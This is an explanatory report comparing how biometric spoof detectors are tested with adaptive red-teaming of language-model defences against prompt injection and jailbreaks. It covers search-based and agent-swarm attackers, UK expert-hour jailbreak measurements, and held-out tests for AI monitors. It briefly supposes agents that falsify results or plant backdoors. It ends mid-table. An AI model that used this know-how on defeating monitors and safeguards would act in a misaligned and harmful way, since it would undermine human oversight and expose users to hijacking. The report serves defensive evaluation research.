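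FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists an accept rate of 0.00% for a face verification product from iProov. With 2,100 attempts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.14%, but only if every attempt were independent, and only for attacks that follow the same recipes. Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* reports a rate of 1.05% for another vendor, Aware, which would match 22 successes in 2,100 attempts. Since no attack type may have more than ten successes, these would have to come from at least three types, so a buyer could rule out a disastrous result for any single type.

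The alliance's main safeguard is that four of the eight Level B types must suit the technology of the product under test. For example, a laboratory might choose an ink that works on an infrared camera. This requirement makes it harder to pass with a detector built only for standard fakes, but the vendor receives these recipes in advance too. The share has stayed at half since 2020, when it was three types out of six.

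Both schemes revise their attacks as well. Android recommends specific brands of glue and gelatine, which makes preparation easy, but it tells manufacturers to ask for its latest guidance and to devise their own tests when a new kind of sensor or attack appears. FIDO certificates for face verification expire. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* quotes the alliance's head, Shikiar, as saying that re-certification requirements would come eventually. Vendors have a say in such revisions, since one of the editors of the current FIDO rules is from iProov. This is normal for an industry standard, and vendors know the attacks well, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass.

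A laboratory could keep some recipes secret until the test is over, but vendors would then have less chance to object to an unfair fake, and results from different laboratories would be harder to compare. Neither scheme requires secret recipes, so a pass does not show how a detector handles a material its developers have never seen. Researchers have measured that separately in public competitions.

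## Public tests of spoof detectors on attack types they have not seen

Early papers on iris spoof detection often reported near-perfect accuracy. Czajka and Bowyer (2018) say in *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* that these papers used idealised versions of the problem, and that later papers with more realistic tests reported lower accuracy. A detector trained on printed irises might, for instance, learn to spot the dots of one kind of printer. To find out whether it can detect attack types it has not seen, testers have to train it on some types and test it on others.

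### The LivDet competitions

The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University started LivDet, a competition for fingerprint spoof detectors, in 2009 and have held it about every two years since. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Entrants train a detector on supplied images of real and fake fingers and submit the software, which the organisers then run on new images. The detector scores each image from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as a real finger.

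The first three editions used much the same materials, so entrants could tune their detectors to them. In 2015 the organisers added materials to the test that were not in the training images. From 2017 to 2021, every test material was new. In 2017, for example, entrants trained on wood glue and two silicones, and the organisers tested on gelatine, latex and a liquid form of one of the silicones. These are the average error rates of the three best algorithms in each edition:

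| Edition | Algorithms entered | Test materials | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | Some new | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 2017 | 17 | All new | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 12 | All new | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2021 | 23 | All new | 1.1% | 27.0% |

Until 2019, the best detectors seemed to work well on new materials, but the 2017 test was easier than it appeared. Some people's fingerprints were in both the training and test images, and a novice made some of the fakes. Micheletto and colleagues think this helps explain why the liquid silicone was easy to detect in 2017, but in 2019, after detectors had trained on the same materials, it was about as hard to detect as the others.

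Part of the jump in 2021 came from the choice of training materials, which for the first time included nothing like glue. Two glue-like materials were the hardest in the test. An experiment in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) supports this explanation. The researchers took the numerical features that 13 of the algorithms extract from an image and trained a simple classifier on fakes of one material at a time. For all 13, the classifier did worst on one scanner's ordinary fakes when it had trained on silicone and had to recognise the two glue-like materials. With features from the winning algorithm of that challenge, its accuracy was 86% after training on silicone and 99.8% after training on glue. A result for "unseen materials" therefore depends heavily on how closely they resemble the training materials.

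### A new way of making fakes

The organisers also introduced a new way of making fakes in 2021. All the training fakes came from volunteers who had pressed a finger into a mould. For half of the test fakes, the organisers photographed fingerprints left on a phone screen, enhanced the image and printed it on a transparent sheet, which served as the mould. This method, called ScreenSpoof, doesn't need the victim's cooperation. Its developers had already tried it on the three winning algorithms from 2019, in *Are spoofs from latent fingerprints a real threat...?* (2020). They found it about as effective as fakes made with the victim's cooperation.

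The table gives the miss rates of three algorithms on the two scanners in the competition. All three had false alarm rates below 3%.

| Algorithm's developer | Green Bit scanner, ordinary fakes | Green Bit, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog scanner, ordinary fakes | Dermalog, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 2.7% | 13.6% | 0.04% | 28.7% |
| Jinglianwen | 8.2% | 54.1% | 2.8% | 95.1% |
| Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences | 37.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 24.7% |

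Megvii's algorithm had the highest overall accuracy in its challenge. On the Dermalog scanner, it missed only one of 2,460 ordinary fakes but more than a quarter of the ScreenSpoof fakes. All 13 algorithms in the challenge did worse against ScreenSpoof than against ordinary fakes on that scanner. A new attack isn't always harder to detect, though, since four of the algorithms did better against ScreenSpoof on the Green Bit scanner.

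Casula and colleagues also tested the simple classifier on fakes that were no longer new to it. They trained it on images from 11 of the 41 people in the test set, which covered all the materials, and tested it on the other 30 people. On ScreenSpoof fakes from the Dermalog scanner, accuracy with Megvii's features was 98%, compared with 84% for the original algorithm. With Jinglianwen's features, accuracy on the Green Bit scanner rose from 69% to 97.5%. The comparison is rough, because accuracy combines misses with false alarms and the test groups differ slightly, but it suggests that the algorithms already extracted most of the information needed to recognise these fakes and lacked only examples to show which features mattered.

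### The 2025 edition

For the latest edition, described by Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, the organisers supplied no training images, and entrants had to choose their own and declare them. Only four algorithms took part, three for ordinary scanners and one for photos of fingers taken with a phone. On the Green Bit scanner, the three had these error rates:

| Algorithm's developer | False alarm rate | Ordinary fakes missed | ScreenSpoof fakes missed |
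|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP, a Brazilian university | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
| Dermalog | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| Jiiov | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

ScreenSpoof was still a serious problem four years after its introduction, but it can no longer be assumed to be an unseen attack for every detector. Dermalog and Jiiov trained on data from LivDet 2021, which may have included ScreenSpoof fakes. UNIFESP used only data from 2017 and earlier, yet missed the fewest ScreenSpoof fakes. The ordinary fakes included latex, which had appeared in several earlier editions of LivDet. Letting entrants choose their training data is realistic, but it means some detectors may have been trained on an attack that others have not.

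The results are also hard to generalise. In a separate challenge that combined spoof detection with fingerprint matching, Dermalog's entry missed 96% of the fakes, so the entry's performance may depend on how the company configured it. The corresponding iris competition had about seven entries, and Dermalog won all four evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025).

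The University of Cagliari says it will not share the 2025 fingerprint test data publicly. This keeps future entrants from training on the fake fingerprints in the data, but also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### NIST's test of face spoof detectors

NIST ran a much larger test of face spoof detectors in 2023. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The detectors were software-only and analyzed stored photos and videos, so the test did not cover infrared cameras or systems that require the user to turn their head. The data contained about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 normal images.

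Developers did not know which attack types NIST would use. All nine were publicly documented, however, so a developer might already have trained its detector on any of them. After the test, NIST named only the types that several developers could detect well and identified the others by number.

NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, using five of the nine attack types. For images in which someone holds up a photo or screen, it also tested zoomed-in versions that cut out the person's hands and the edges of the photo or screen. The table shows miss rates when the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal images. The last column combines the four algorithms by adding their scores.

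| Attack type | ID R&D | Cyberlink | Kakao | STCON | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 10% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Silicone mask | 2% | 1% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 42% | 13% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 42% | 1.2% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |
| Photo or screen | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 60% | 3% | 6% | 0% |

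None of the 82 algorithms did well on everything. The lowest worst-case miss rate was 42%, from the ID R&D algorithm in the table. Cyberlink's algorithm would have looked excellent without the zoomed-in images. It missed 1.6% of photos and screens when their edges and the person's hands were visible but 60% when they were not, which suggests that it relied on those clues. An attacker could remove them by standing closer to the camera.

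The four algorithms have different weaknesses, so they do much better together. This suggests that running several AI monitors in parallel may also help. But Ngan and colleagues chose algorithms that had done well in the same test, so the combined figures are probably too optimistic. Even the combination missed 10% of Type 4 attacks. With any single algorithm, missing no more than 1% of Type 4 attacks would have meant flagging at least 20% of normal images.

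These may still be NIST's latest results for spoof detection. NIST's page on its face tests, updated in April 2025, does not list spoof detection among the tracks that accept repeat submissions.

### Leaving one attack type out

Researchers without access to a hidden test set can use the data they have to simulate a new type of attack on a detector already in service. In a leave-one-attack-out test, they remove one attack type from the training data, train the detector on the others and test it on the type they removed. They repeat this for every type.

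*Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* (Khodabakhsh and Akhtar, 2021) tested detectors on face attack types held out of their training. It used 966 videos of 13 attack types, including masks, makeup and paper glasses, and compared detectors by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. One earlier detector, CDC, made no errors on two of the held-out types, but its rate was 43.5% for makeup that disguises the wearer. Three of the other four earlier detectors did worse on this makeup than the 50% expected from random guessing, and one reached 72%.

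Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's own detector had a worst-case rate of 9.7% when it was trained on examples of all 13 types, and 33.5% when the type under test was left out. Adding five videos of the missing type to the training data reduced this to 18.3%. The first few attacks of a new kind are therefore particularly dangerous, but a defender who notices them can quickly recover some of the lost performance.

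They also built a detector that trained only on normal videos and flagged anything unusual, so every attack was new to it. Its worst-case rate was 27.1%, compared with 33.5% for the detector trained on attacks and 28.5% for the best earlier detector. It did worse than the detector trained on attacks on several individual types, such as silicone masks. The test set had only 65 normal videos, so one video changes the false alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between 27.1% and 28.5% is weak evidence that the new detector is better than the earlier one.

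Khodabakhsh and Akhtar treat the worst result across the 13 rounds as a rough estimate of how the detector would handle the most effective unknown attack. This estimate could easily be too optimistic. Researchers already know about the held-out type, and the training data may include similar attacks. When silicone masks are held out, for example, the training data still include four other kinds of mask or false head. Researchers who adjust a detector after seeing the results of all 13 rounds are no longer testing it on unknown attacks. The equal error rate also uses a different threshold for each attack type, but an operator has to choose one threshold before knowing which attack will come.

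### Why a rational attacker makes the worst case matter

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar focus on the worst case because of how they expect attackers to behave. They model an attack as a game in which the defender first chooses a detector and the attacker then chooses an attack. The attacker's expected payoff from an attack is:

payoff = r(1 − p) − fp − c

Here *r* is the reward for success, *p* is the chance that the detector catches the attack, *f* is the penalty for being caught and *c* is the cost of carrying out the attack. The formula can be rearranged as *r* − *p*(*r* + *f*) − *c*. Since *r* and *f* are the same for every attack, the attacker's choice depends only on *p* and *c*. If all the attacks within the attacker's budget cost the same, the attacker picks the one the detector is least likely to catch. The defender should then choose the detector with the highest detection rate on the attack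 type it catches least often. ISO/IEC give the same reasoning for reporting the maximum miss rate.

In NIST's results, judging detectors by their worst miss rate instead of their average can change which one looks best. Averaged over the six rows of the table, Cyberlink's miss rate is 15.8% and ID R&D's is 16.1%. But an attacker who knew both products' weaknesses would succeed 60% of the time against Cyberlink and 42% of the time against ID R&D.

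The assumption about costs can change which attack a rational attacker would choose. Suppose success is worth 100 and being caught carries a penalty of 50. A custom mask costs 60 and the detector catches it 20% of the time, so the expected payoff is 80 − 10 − 60 = 10. A printed photo costs 5 and the detector catches it 40% of the time, so the expected payoff is 60 − 20 − 5 = 35. A rational attacker would use the photo, even though the detector is worse at catching the mask. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar acknowledge that cheap attacks will be more common, but measuring costs was outside their study's scope, so they assume the worst case, in which every attack costs nothing. They also suggest grouping attackers by budget and finding the worst case for each group, much as the ISO standard does with attack potential.

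The assumption that attackers know the detection rates is more debatable. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar expect attackers to learn the rates through trial and error and from other attackers. This is plausible when the target is a phone that anyone can buy and practise on, but less plausible when the attacker is an AI agent that the operator shuts down after one alarm.

Designing a detector for the worst case can also make it less accurate against other attacks. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar focused their detector's training on whichever attacks it handled worst. When all 13 types were in the training data, this cut the worst-case error rate from the previous best of 15.4% to 9.7%, but earlier detectors did better on most individual types. The tradeoff is worthwhile if attackers search for weaknesses, but not if they mostly hold up photos.

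### New to the detector, but not designed against it

In all these tests, the testers chose the attacks without studying the detector. LivDet's organisers give every entrant the same fakes, and NIST uses stored images. When a fake gets past a detector, nobody works out why and makes a better one. The miss rate for unseen attacks is closer than the miss rate for familiar ones to what an adaptive attacker could achieve, but it still leaves out the attacker's response to the defence. An adaptive attacker could start with the fakes that succeeded in LivDet and improve them.

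Khodabakhsh and Akhtar also distinguish unknown attacks from attacks designed around a particular detector's weaknesses, and their experiments do not cover the second kind. They know of no way to prove that a detector can resist such attacks, and write that a detector has to "survive the test of time".

LivDet 2025 came closer with a new challenge on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool a detector. The organisers calculated the changes using a stand-in detector trained on fingerprints from LivDet 2015, not the entrants' own detectors. They altered images of fakes until the stand-in accepted them, then tested the entrants' detectors on the altered images.

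The effect varied widely between detectors. For one ScreenSpoof material, the changes raised Jiiov's miss rate from 31% to 78% but reduced UNIFESP's from 27% to 1%. Dermalog's detector often could not process the altered images, which would normally mean a rejection. Orrù and colleagues call these attacks "relatively naive" and think that UNIFESP's detector did well because it worked differently from the stand-in. Its 1% miss rate is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who saw the rate fall would try something else. The changes were also purely digital, so the test did not show whether anyone could make a physical fake with the same effect.

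Developers could run a similar test on an AI monitor by leaving a whole attack strategy out of its training data. They might train the monitor on examples of stolen passwords and hidden backdoors, then test it on an agent that falsifies experimental results. A high miss rate would reveal a weakness before any red team started work. If the monitor missed few attacks, developers would know only that it can recognise one strategy it was not trained on. A red team would still need to see how the monitor responds and revise the attack, as researchers have done with defences for language models.

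## Twelve language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to break twelve published defences for language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers revised their attacks until they worked, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

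Nasr and colleagues tested two of the twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's safeguards. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and the attack is in text written by an outsider, as in the agent hijacking that CAISI tested.

They tested eight of the ten in AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used, on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of these goals that the attacker achieved. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's standard text, and the search is a program that kept revising its attacks. The last column shows how much useful work the agent still did when nobody attacked it.

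| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
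| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The retesters measured the fixed-attack figures themselves; MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Several defences did little even against the fixed attack, so adaptive testing was hardly needed to show that they were weak. It mattered most for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which looked excellent against the fixed attack but not against adaptive ones.

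PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running. A detector that interferes with so much normal work ought to stop more attacks, so its 71% result doesn't show that PIGuard is better at telling attacks from normal text.

The other four defences had different tests. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an added instruction optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist them. StruQ, an earlier training method against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that their detector missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

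### Search programs and human attackers

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They therefore gave themselves a generous budget and picked the method they thought most likely to work.

In the search against agents, one language model wrote new attacks, another scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program passed a selection of past attempts back to the first model. The search could make up to 800 tries per scenario but rarely needed that many. In the set-ups in the table, the median successful search took 13 to 46 tries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

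For the four defences outside AgentDojo, the team trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that work. The attacking model got 32 sessions of five tries at each example. A third method, which needs access to the target model's internal calculations, succeeded 96% of the time against RPO.

These attackers could practise freely, and the search program received the detectors' scores and verdicts after each try. The success rates would probably be lower if an operator withheld that feedback or cut off an attacker after the first few alarms.

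The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was running. Both the participants and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the program ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two, so one run of the program did roughly as well as a strong individual.

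Some of the contest's success rates are also hard to interpret. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 44% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting might have made the agent easier to attack, but it seems at least as likely that the two challenges attracted different people or different amounts of effort.

### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

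One reason is that attacks usually enter a public collection because they worked on the models of the time. Later models may resist them without any added defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven add-on defences in the table, so a developer who used it to test a useless defence on that model would have reported a perfect result. The search succeeded against the same eight set-ups at rates from 47% to 81%. Its success rate was 75% against the undefended model and higher against at least one of the defended set-ups.

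Developers may also have built the defence using the same kind of attacks that later test it. Detectors such as PIGuard are trained on collections of known attacks, and training methods such as MetaSecAlign use simulated ones. A good score on similar attacks is little evidence of how the defence handles others. Similarly, a FIDO vendor who has the recipes for the laboratory's fakes can prepare for them.

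The most important reason is that nobody has looked for the weaknesses of this particular defence. In an experiment with MELON, the search program succeeded against the same Llama model 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it had the published method and the code.

An adaptive attack can be weaker than fixed ones. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained another model with the MetaSecAlign method and attacked it in three ways. A set of fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a basic adaptive attack 5.5%, and an attacking model trained specifically against this target 94.0%. Testing with only the basic adaptive attack would have made the defence look stronger than testing with only the fixed attacks.

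### When two success rates can be compared

Developers and buyers use success rates to decide which system is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons have no sound basis. For a comparison to be valid, they say, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and must measure those quantities accurately. They found that red-teaming studies often make a mistake similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

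In one study, a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. But the researchers generated 392 responses per goal for Generation Exploitation and judged the most promising one, while they generated only one for GCG. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the method.

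The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose an attacker has 100 goals and tests two agents. Agent X has a 2% chance of giving in on each try, whatever the goal. Agent Y always gives in on ten of the goals and never on the other 90. After *K* independent tries per goal, the expected success rate is 1 − 0.98ᴷ against X and still 10% against Y:

| Tries per goal | Agent X | Agent Y |
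|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 25 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

X looks five times safer than Y when the attacker gets one try. Y is safer from the sixth try onwards, and by the hundredth the attacker has achieved most goals against X. An operator who blocks an attacker after one failure should therefore prefer X, unless the ten goals on which Y fails are unimportant. Y is the better choice if the operator can't limit tries, and the operator might be able to avoid using it where an attacker could pursue those ten goals.

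*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, under adaptive attack in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance and the tries were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. Some goals must therefore be much harder than others, or later tries must add less than independent ones would.

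Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they made Llama 2's responses more random. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose. The extra randomness gave a small chance of success to many goals that had almost none before, and 49 tries were often enough for one to succeed. A test with one response per goal would have missed nearly all of this increase.

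Success rates can also have different denominators. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the public contest that CAISI described. It reports successes as a share of all attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.2% overall (8,648 of 271,588). But participants submitted only 67,634 attacks for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Neither the 3.2% nor the 12.8% is comparable with the 96% for MetaSecAlign, which is the share of goals achieved within 800 tries.

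Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition, accurate measurement, often fails because of errors by the judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack worked. In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The measured success rates could still be 60% and 46% if the judge's errors were mostly false alarms for the first system and mostly missed successes for the second.

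The choice of judge can have a much larger effect than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one jailbreak method at 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with a language model as judge. Many responses contained no refusal but did not answer the request either. The team also saw a ranking reverse, though of attacks rather than systems. One attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed the number of responses allowed and how they arranged the search.

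In CAISI's hijacking test, both new attacks and repeated tries raised the success rate. The average for repeated tries covers five goals of very unequal importance. One was to send a harmless email, while another was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Success rates differed widely between the goals, and CAISI recommends examining each one separately because even a low rate for stealing data may be serious. Biometric laboratories must also report each attack type separately, but they define the types by how someone makes the attack rather than by what it achieves.

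### Later tests and the developers' reply

A later retest also found that adaptive attacks do better than fixed ones, but by a smaller margin. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the twelve defences on two small models. They compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. On one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

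They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from cases known to be vulnerable. That choice should exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of attack, so it doesn't explain why they found a smaller gap than Nasr and colleagues did. Differences in the models and the attackers' budgets may explain it. The 90% figure therefore applies to particular models and a particular budget, and is a poor guide to how any other defence would do.

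In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), who include the lead developer of StruQ and MetaSecAlign, accept that adaptive attacks defeat MetaSecAlign and blame this partly on having trained it with weak attacks. Their new defence trains a model on the strongest attack found in 240 tries. The search attack from the 2025 retest, given 800 tries per task, had a success rate of 8.8% against the new defence and 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against the new defence and 94.0% against MetaSecAlign.

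This is a large improvement, and one of the co-authors, Chawin Sitawarin, built the search attack for the 2025 retest. But the developers knew these attacks before they finished the defence. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target, because a defence that survives them may still fail against others. Someone outside the project would have to study the new defence and design attacks for it.

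Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The researchers' attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences in most scenarios, although the defences also suit fewer tasks. The twelve defences tested are therefore not a fair sample of the defences a developer could use.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a related defence in which a program outside the model checks each action against fixed rules. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence because they used one small model and one hand-written attack, but it is consistent with the idea that strict limits on an agent's actions are harder to get around than a detector's judgement.

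Attackers have meanwhile become more capable. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon without its external defences. Sixteen AI agents, working in teams that shared notes, tried to make it take an action unrelated to the user's request. Within 150 tries, agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios, while agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13. With up to 320 tries, the agents running on Argon succeeded in 34.

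A tester with only the weaker attackers would have reported a success rate of zero. The attackers also did better when they could read the target's reasoning. One of the weaker models succeeded in 8% of scenarios with this access and in none without it. The target may have been less wary of these harmless goals than it would be of an obvious theft, so success rates for serious attacks could be lower.

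### What the biometric rules would have caught

As Nasr and colleagues describe them, many of the original evaluations would have fallen short of the ISO standard for spoof detectors. The standard requires a separate success rate for each type of attack, so a single rate for a whole collection of attacks does not comply. Evaluators must also describe the testers' experience and knowledge, which would have let readers see whether anyone had used knowledge of the defence to attack it. To give a worst-case rate for a given level of attacker, the evaluators would also have had to rate the effort behind each attack.

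However, following the standard would not have exposed the most serious fault, because it does not require testers to search for better attacks. Under the stricter Common Criteria rule, one repeatable attack is enough to fail a product. Most of the twelve defences would probably fail under that rule at a fairly low attack potential, because successful searches against agents typically took a few dozen tries and anyone can copy the resulting text.

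The retest would not fully conform to the ISO rules either. For most defences, Nasr and colleagues report the search's overall result but not a rate for each type of attack it found. They also report how many tries the search needed, but this measures effort crudely because it counts a program's random variation the same as an expert's planned attempt. UK government testers have instead counted the hours experts need to break a safeguard.

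## UK tests of AI safeguards: effort measured in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. Someone who wants help building a weapon has many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use. The attacker in these tests is a human user, not the model. But many of the safeguards are monitors, so the tests raise some of the same problems as tests of AI control.

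The institute's December 2025 report compares two leading models, released six months apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Attack | Already public | New and complex |
| Success rate | 98% | 89% |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is 42-fold, which the institute describes as roughly 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement "between model generations", which sounds more general than a comparison of two unnamed models on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The "range" of requests was also narrower than readers might assume, because the comparison covered only one category of harmful request, while the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*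 defines universal jailbreaks as working across categories.

The two times also measure different things. For Model A, the expert found and applied a published attack, whereas for Model B the expert had to invent one. In smartcard terms, the first time mostly measures exploitation and the second measures discovery. The comparison is still fair for the day of the test, because an attacker would use a public attack if one worked. But if someone published the attack on Model B and its developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

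The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the effort varied widely even among recent models:

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Two kinds of access | 20 minutes (open weights) | 5 hours (closed weights) |

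Attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The other two differences depend mainly on how much effort developers put into their defences and where they apply them. A buyer who saw only the five-hour figure for biological misuse could badly overestimate how well the same model resists other requests.

OpenAI's April 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.5 reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version stopped the attack. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. It also doesn't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour test,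 which covered a different kind of misuse.

### Equal hours, unequal attacks

Hours are easy to understand, and if the same testers need hours to break safeguards when they once needed minutes, the safeguards have probably improved. But time is only one factor in attack potential, alongside skill, knowledge, access and equipment. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

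On ENISA's smartcard scale, the 40-fold rise would add just one point for discovery time. The difference in expertise would matter more, because inventing an attack takes more skill than looking one up. ENISA designed the scale for hardware attacks that can take months, so it is probably too coarse for jailbreaks.

Suppose an expert takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for each of two systems. For System X, the expert uses an ordinary account and public information, and the result is a text that anyone can paste in. For System Y, the expert needs a confidential description of the monitor, specialised attack software and a verified business account. Each repeat then takes a competent user three hours with the same software and another verified account. The points below come from the April 2025 draft standard for injection attacks, leaving out its two factors that don't apply here:

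| Factor | X, discovery | X, exploitation | Y, discovery | Y, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 14 | 11 |

The attack on X scores 6, too low for any rating, while the attack on Y scores 25, which earns a rating of "enhanced basic". Nearly half of the gap comes from the knowledge, equipment and access needed to discover the attack, and the rest from the effort needed to repeat it. Reporting only "seven hours" for each system would leave out these differences.

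Tools can also reduce the expert hours needed without any change in the safeguards. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert using such a technique may need little time but a lot of computing power.

Experience also reduces the hours an attack takes. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on Model B, but gives no estimate. Its team had already worked on jailbreaks for about two years, which the seven hours do not include. Unless testers rate how difficult an attack would be for outsiders, as ENISA requires for smartcards, a more experienced team could make a new model look weaker than an old one.

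### Different testers and unfinished searches

The institute's published times don't show how much its testers differ. An experiment by FAR.AI, a research organisation, suggests that expertise matters a lot. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

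| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert-guided combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
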